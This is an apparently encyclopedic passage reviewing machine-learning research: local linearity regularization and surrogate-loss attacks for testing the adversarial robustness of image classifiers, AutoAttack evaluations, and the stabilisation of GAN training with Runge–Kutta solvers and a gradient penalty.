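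An ImageNet result complicates the explanation that linearity caused the improvement. When the team dropped the gradient penalty and kept only γ, the score fell from 47.0% to 41.3%, only 1.6 points above adversarial training, so most of the gain depended on penalising the gradient as well. In theory γ should nearly suffice, because for the usual classification loss a small γ also keeps the gradient term small, up to an approximation error.

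The fivefold speedup depends on the baseline. LLR used 2 PGD steps on ImageNet, while adversarial training used 30. On CIFAR-10, four steps of adversarial training had been almost as good as sixteen, so a baseline with fewer steps might have narrowed the gap in training time. The best CIFAR-10 networks trained with LLR used 10 or 15 steps, which is no saving. With two steps and only the γ penalty, LLR reached 44.50% on CIFAR-10, while two-step adversarial training got 0%. With one step, LLR also failed, reaching only 1.60%.

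LLR also failed at the larger ImageNet radius of 16/255. It classified 6.1% of images correctly under attack, about the same as adversarial training (6.3%), and its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 51.2% against 64.1%. Qin and coauthors suspected that the task was unreasonable at this radius. A perturbation is supposed to leave the picture looking the same to a person, but in one of their examples the attack erased the curb beside a bobsled and drew faint objects on the white background.

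### Aiming at each wrong class

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack that separated these methods and studies how the quantity that PGD maximizes affects what it finds. Qin was third of the six authors. An evaluator wants to know whether the network's answer is wrong, but that yes-or-no quantity has no useful gradient, so PGD increases a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A common choice is the margin loss, which is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the true class. The attack succeeds if this becomes positive.

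The margin loss follows whichever wrong class is ahead at the moment, and that class may never overtake the true one. The paper illustrates this with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single input value. To put numbers to it, let the input change by any δ between −1 and 1, and let the two wrong logits minus the true logit be

- δ − 1.2 for class 1, and
- −2δ − 1.2 for class 2.

Class 1 never wins, since its difference reaches at most −0.2, at δ = 1. Class 2 wins at δ = −1, where its difference is 0.8. If PGD starts to the right of zero, class 1 is ahead, so the search moves right and gets stuck at −0.2. If it starts to the left, it moves left and finds the error. Two random starts therefore succeed with probability 1 − ½ × ½ = 75%. The MultiTargeted attack instead uses one run for class 1 and one for class 2, which always succeeds because each run climbs a single straight line.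 In a more extreme version of the example, fewer starting points lead to the error, and two runs with the margin loss succeed only 25% of the time.

The researchers repeated the test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, giving each attack two runs. The attack using the margin loss found 96.16% of the possible errors. It found all the errors when both wrong classes were reachable, but 92.39% when only one was. A good classifier usually confuses an image with few other classes, so this attack misses more errors on the networks that most need a strong test.

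They also proved that if a network with C classes is exactly linear on the set of allowed inputs, and the set is convex, MultiTargeted finds the worst input within C − 1 runs. Each logit difference is then linear, and gradient ascent on a linear function over a convex set cannot get stuck at a local maximum. The largest of the C − 1 maxima is the worst case. If the attack failed on such a network, that would prove the network robust on that set.

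Real networks meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem does not show how close a particular network comes. The authors constructed an example with a non-convex set in which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed than MultiTargeted, even though the model is linear. For a deep network, the theorem explains why MultiTargeted should work well but does not guarantee that it will.

The experiments fit this explanation. At the time, Madry's group and the TRADES team each kept a public leaderboard of attacks on one of their CIFAR-10 networks. A version of MultiTargeted that also included runs with the margin loss took first place on both, reducing accuracy to 44.03% on Madry's network and 53.07% on the TRADES network. The best earlier attacks had reached 44.51% and 53.44%, and ordinary PGD, carefully tuned and with similar computation, reached 44.51% and 53.70%. These gains are small,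 but ordinary PGD had stopped improving with more restarts. On Madry's network, MultiTargeted with one start per class did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of starts.

On MNIST, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack, reducing the accuracy of Madry's network to 88.21%, while MultiTargeted reduced it to 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues compared the gradients at a hundred random points around test images and found that this network was much less linear than the CIFAR-10 networks. On a smaller MNIST network that was closer to linear, MultiTargeted was again the stronger attack.

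### Independent tests

A defence tested only by its inventors often looks better than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack so that anyone could run the same strong test without tuning it. It combines four attacks:

- two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which aims at nine wrong classes in turn;
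- an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer; and
- a random search that uses no gradients, so obfuscation cannot mislead it.

An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks whose outputs involve no randomness. For 13 of them, accuracy fell more than 10 points below the published figure, and for some it fell to zero.

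The LLR network was the only one of the 49 whose accuracy under AutoAttack was not lower than the reported figure. AutoAttack measured 52.84%, against the 52.81% that Qin's team had reported, a difference of three images. The team's own test had used more computation than AutoAttack, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. This is strong evidence that the CIFAR-10 result was genuine and that LLR did not merely make the network's errors harder for attacks to find. The evidence doesn't cover ImageNet, where the only network Croce and Hein tested at 4/255 was another team's. Its accuracy fell from 33.38% to 27.6%.

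The same test included the IBP network for MNIST at radius 0.3. Its accuracy under attack fell from the published 93.88% to 92.83%, but no attack within that radius can push it below its verified accuracy of 91.95%, a guarantee the LLR network lacks.

Later results also support aiming at each wrong class. Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of their PGD attack, and the targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The LLR network's accuracy was 55.46% under the untargeted version and 52.85% under the targeted one. The comparison somewhat favoured the targeted version, which got nine runs while the untargeted version got five. On MNIST the untargeted version usually did better, as Gowal's team had also found.

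No single surrogate loss is reliable, however. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant leaves every answer unchanged, but pushes the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow. One network in Croce and Hein's test was 89.48% accurate under PGD with cross-entropy but 0% accurate under their targeted attack. The targeted attack also had failures, though milder ones. On one defence with a discontinuous output, it reduced accuracy only to 32.34%, while the gradient-free search reduced it to 20.44%.

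Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, switched between losses during a single run. With 100 steps and no restarts, switching beat the single losses on all 25 networks they tested. MultiTargeted is therefore best seen as one strong part of a test, and its authors also used it that way when they added the margin loss.

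### Later training methods

The linearity penalty is also useful in fast adversarial training, which takes only one gradient step per update. Such training often goes well for several epochs and then collapses: accuracy under strong attack suddenly falls to zero. In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, Li and Yu (2022) found that the error of the straight-line prediction jumps at the collapse, and they added a penalty almost identical to γ. Unlike LLR, their method keeps the ordinary adversarial loss alongside the penalty, and it works with a single step.

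On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain one-step training scored 0.0% under AutoAttack. Li and Yu's method scored 44.3%, or 45.8% with an extra measure against overfitting. Seven-step adversarial training reached 43.4% and took more than three times as long per epoch. Another one-step method, which starts from a random perturbation, also prevented the collapse, scoring 41.5% without the penalty.

Researchers seeking the highest accuracy, regardless of compute, took a different approach. Gowal, Qin and three colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, to find out which design choices matter. Qin was the second author. Their final method had no linearity penalty. It combined TRADES with a much larger network of 267 million parameters, a smoother activation function and weight averaging, which evaluates the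 network using a running average of its weights instead of their latest values. Weight averaging alone added 1.41 points to the baseline trained only on CIFAR-10.

The recipe reached 57.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, up from the previous best of 53.74%. With 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, it reached 65.88%, up from 59.53%. About half of the second gain came from using a larger network, since the improvement at equal size was 3.27 points. In a separate experiment, increasing the extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised accuracy by 1.83 points, but increasing them to a million lowered it by 0.23 points, probably because the added images resembled CIFAR-10 less and less.

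Gowal and colleagues checked these results with both AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, which agreed to within 0.1 points on the largest networks. They also cited the LLR paper for a rule of thumb that fewer than seven PGD steps often cause obfuscation, although four steps were enough in that paper's own CIFAR-10 experiment. They noted that verified accuracy was still well below accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, IBP's verified accuracy was 32.04%, compared with their 65.88% under attack.

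AutoAttack has since become the standard first test. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* uses it to rank more than 120 networks, and its organisers also invite attacks designed for particular defences, in case developers learn to beat AutoAttack itself. In 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page listed three results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The highest was 71.1%, for a network that Peng and colleagues published in 2023, though with so few networks listed, the record may well be higher. This network scored 18 points above the LLR network, but under attack it still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images, including those it gets wrong without an attack.

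## Training generative adversarial networks with differential equation solvers

Qin's other first-author paper, *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020), is about stable training rather than verifying specifications. Qin, Wu and colleagues examined why a common way of training image generators often fails. Like local linearity regularization, their remedy includes a gradient penalty, but the gradient is taken with respect to a network's weights instead of an image's pixels.

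A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The two networks may keep adjusting to each other without converging, or the generator may produce only a few kinds of image.

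### Two players and a differential equation

Let φ be the discriminator's weights and θ the generator's, with losses L_D and L_G. Simultaneous gradient descent updates both players at once:

φ_new = φ − h∇_φ L_D(φ, θ)  and  θ_new = θ − h∇_θ L_G(φ, θ),

where h is the step size, or learning rate. As h shrinks towards zero, the updates trace out a smooth path, which solves the differential equation

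dφ/dt = −∇_φ L_D,  dθ/dt = −∇_θ L_G.

The ordinary update is therefore Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. Each step moves in a straight line along the current direction for a time h. The true path curves, so each step lands slightly off it. This gap is the discretization error.

Researchers had often blamed gradient descent for the instability of GANs and had adapted the networks and training procedures to compensate. Qin and her co-authors hypothesised that the continuous path that training approximates in discrete steps is stable, and that discretization error causes the instability. If they were right, a more accurate solver should make training more stable.

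### The game xy

The simplest illustration has one player choosing x to minimise xy and the other choosing y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0, and the smooth path obeys

dx/dt = −y,  dy/dt = x.

The squared distance from the solution, x² + y², changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the path circles the solution at a constant distance. A plain gradient step of size h moves to (x − hy, y + hx), which multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% in 100 steps. The distance grows at any step size, though more slowly with smaller steps.

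A fourth-order Runge–Kutta step (RK4) samples the direction of motion v at four points before it moves. Writing z for the pair (x, y), it computes

k₁ = v(z),  k₂ = v(z + ½hk₁),  k₃ = v(z + ½hk₂),  k₄ = v(z + hk₃),

z_new = z + (h/6)(k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄).

From (1, 0) with step size h = 0.1, the four directions are (0, 1), (−0.05, 1), (−0.05, 0.9975) and (−0.09975, 0.995). A step along their weighted average leads to (0.995004, 0.099833), which matches the true path to six decimal places. Euler's method leads to (1, 0.1), which is outside the circle.

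In this game, each RK4 step multiplies the distance by √(1 − h⁶/72 + h⁸/576). After 100 steps at h = 0.1, the distance has shrunk by less than one part in a million. RK4 needs four gradient evaluations per step, so Euler's method can take 400 steps at h = 0.025 with the same number of evaluations. With Euler's method, the distance still grows by 13%.

RK4 stops the outward spiral, but it doesn't reach the solution either, because the path it follows so accurately never gets there.

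### When the smooth path converges

An accurate solver is useful only if the smooth path it follows leads to a good solution. Qin and her co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, a path that starts close enough to a local Nash equilibrium converges to it. At such a point, neither player can gain by slightly changing its own weights. The proof requires each player's loss to be flat or curve upwards in that player's own weights, and at least one of the two losses to curve upwards in every direction. The coupling between the players must also have full rank, so that no direction is both flat for one player and irrelevant to the other. The game xy fails the curvature condition because xy is linear in each variable.

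Suppose the second player's equation becomes dy/dt = x − ay, where a is a small amount of damping. The smooth path now spirals inwards, and the distance shrinks roughly as e^(−at/2). Plain gradient steps still spiral outwards whenever h is larger than a, which is the situation the hypothesis describes. With a = 0.1 and h = 0.2, 100 plain steps increase the distance about 2.7 times, while the smooth path over the same time reduces it to about 37% of its starting value. RK4 stays close to the smooth path and also converges.

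Making the players' coupling c times stronger makes the path circle about c times faster but doesn't change how quickly it converges. This agrees with the paper's theoretical result that rotation speed does not affect the convergence rate. But plain gradient descent needs a step smaller than a/c², so a coupling ten times stronger requires steps a hundred times smaller.

### The regulariser

RK4 has some discretization error too. The error grows when the gradients are large and change quickly along the path. Qin's team therefore added a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

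L_D + η‖∇_θ L_G‖²,

where η sets the strength of the penalty and the second term is the squared length of the generator's gradient. Only the discriminator minimises this penalty. It learns to judge images in a way that doesn't push the generator too hard.

The penalty also changes the game. In the xy example, suppose the generator chooses x and the discriminator chooses y. The generator's gradient is y, the penalty is ηy², and the discriminator's equation becomes dy/dt = x − 2ηy. This is the damped game with a = 2η, so the penalty makes a path that would circle forever converge instead. Success with the solver and the penalty together is therefore weaker support for the hypothesis than it appears, since the penalty can stabilise a game even when the solver makes no error.

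### Experiments on images

The team trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with second-order and fourth-order Runge–Kutta solvers. They did not use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, or spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input. Both are common in GAN training. Combined with the regulariser, the solvers stabilised training, and the method outperformed several strong baselines on both datasets. Training took less than twice as long, though runs could still fail by producing values that were not numbers.

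The usual score for such images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that an image classifier extracts from generated and real images; a lower score is better. FID does not detect when a generator has merely memorised its training images. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023), which Qin co-authored, proposed a measure that accounts for novelty as well as fidelity and diversity.

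### Testing the hypothesis

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021) carried out the most direct test in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*. It was not fully independent, since Yan Wu was also second author of Qin's paper and the researchers thanked Qin for discussions. The team used backward error analysis, which looks for a modified differential equation that the discrete steps follow more closely than the original.

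Take a game in which the discriminator raises a quantity E, the generator lowers it, and both use step size h. Simultaneous gradient descent then behaves, to a good approximation, like smooth play in which the discriminator's loss is

−E + (h/4)‖∇_φ E‖² − (h/4)‖∇_θ E‖².

The last term lowers the discriminator's loss as the generator's gradient grows, and the generator's loss contains a matching term. These interaction terms push the players away from the equilibrium. For the game xy at h = 0.1, the modified equation predicts that the distance from the equilibrium grows by 65% in 100 steps, and the actual growth is 64%.

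Qin's regulariser has the same form as the harmful term but the opposite sign, so under plain gradient descent it would cancel some of the discretization error. Because RK4 already removes nearly all of that error, the regulariser mostly adds damping when used with RK4.

To test the effect on real networks, Rosca and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 using gradient descent without momentum or adaptive step sizes. They tried four learning rates for each player, repeated each setting with five random seeds and compared the best tenth of the runs. RK4 did better than simultaneous gradient descent. Adding penalties that cancelled only the interaction terms brought gradient descent up to RK4's performance without a solver. With these penalties, gradient descent also matched the best score reached with Adam, although it needed more iterations and varied more between seeds. The RK4 result is good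 evidence that discretization error harms GAN training, because RK4 did better without any extra penalty.

The effect depends on the game, however. Many GANs use a different, non-saturating generator loss, so the two players' losses are not exact opposites. With that loss, taking turns gave little advantage over moving simultaneously, although it had helped considerably in the original game. Cancelling the interaction terms also did not help at every learning rate. The team concluded that removing discretization error is not enough in practice, and noted that Qin's team had observed this too.

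### Problems with the smooth path

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) had already explained part of the reason in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, using a GAN with one weight per player. All the real data sit at zero, the generator outputs a single number, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin. The discriminator pushes the generator's output towards zero and grows steeper as it does so. Its slope is steepest when the output reaches zero, so it pushes the output past zero.

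The smooth path stays at a constant distance from the solution, as in the game xy. Mescheder and his co-authors argued that real images can cause the same problem because they occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The discriminator then need not become flat in the directions that lead off the surface. A perfect solver would not fix this, but suitable gradient penalties make training converge locally.

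The smooth path can also approach a set of points that contains no solution, in which case following it more accurately does not help. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) constructed two-dimensional games where this happens, with objectives almost as simple as xy.

Deliberately departing from the path sometimes works better. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original point. On the game xy at h = 0.1, it reduces the distance to the equilibrium by about 39% in 100 steps, with half as many gradient evaluations per step as RK4. Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis (2021) pointed out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* that extragradient and plain gradient descent both reduce to the same differential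 equation as the step size goes to zero. On this game, therefore, extragradient converges and gradient descent diverges only because they depart from that equation's path in different ways. On this evidence, Qin's hypothesis is right about one cause of instability but too broad as a general explanation.

### Discretization error outside games

Qin later co-authored *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which studied ordinary training, where a single network minimises a single loss. Near a minimum with curvature λ, the smooth path always converges, but a gradient step of size h multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − hλ. Training is therefore unstable in any direction where λ exceeds 2/h. At h = 0.1 the limit is 20. A curvature of 25 multiplies the distance by −1.5, so each step carries the weights across the minimum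 and further away from it.

The team derived a differential equation, the principal flow, that reproduces this behaviour. Along each direction of curvature λ, it multiplies the gradient by

log(1 − hλ)/(hλ).

For small hλ this is close to −1, which gives ordinary descent. When hλ exceeds 1, the logarithm becomes complex, which produces the oscillation. When hλ exceeds 2, the logarithm's real part becomes positive, so the flow climbs instead of descending. The equation is exact for a quadratic loss. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it predicted changes in the gradient along the most sharply curved direction much better than the ordinary smooth path did.

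The same study found a benefit in discretization error. The team adjusted the learning rate automatically according to an estimate of the error, using

h = 2/‖Hg‖ᵖ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and g is the gradient scaled to length one. Lower values of p allow more error. Training with p = 1 was stable, but Rosca and colleagues found that runs with more discretization error tended to be more accurate on test data. They recommended p = 0.5 as a compromise. The link is a correlation, and they noted that curvature might explain it, since runs with more error also ended in flatter regions of the loss. Even so, it is a reason not to carry the 2020 remedy over to ordinary training without checking test accuracy.

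Later work on Runge–Kutta optimisers is consistent with this. *Learning by solving differential equations* (2025) adapted them to general deep learning and reported gains from modifying the basic method. *Adaptive Runge-Kutta Step Control Buys Training Loss, Not Generalization* (2026) compared methods given equal computation and found that adaptive step control lowered training loss but did not improve performance on new data.

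### Whether the method was taken up

The solver did not become a standard way to train GANs. *LEAD* (2020), a rival physics-inspired optimiser from the same year, was combined with Adam and reached an FID of 11.22 on CIFAR-10. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple modern baseline. It uses Adam without momentum, has no differential equation solver, and reaches an FID of 1.96 on CIFAR-10 when generating images of a specified class. Much of that improvement comes from newer network designs, so the two scores are not a fair comparison of the optimisers.

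Huang and colleagues stabilised training by penalising the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input images. In a test on images of stacked digits, training diverged when they applied the penalty only to real images and became stable when they also applied it to generated ones. The generator receives its gradient through the discriminator's response to generated images, so the penalty on those images also tends to reduce the quantity that Qin's regulariser targets. The regulariser in the 2020 method therefore closely resembles a penalty in current use, whether or not it had any direct influence.

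Researchers still use differential equations to study GAN training. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) also treats training as a continuous system, but it traces the instability to the loss's second derivatives and adds a feedback controller to change the system's path. Qin's team had aimed to follow the original path more accurately.
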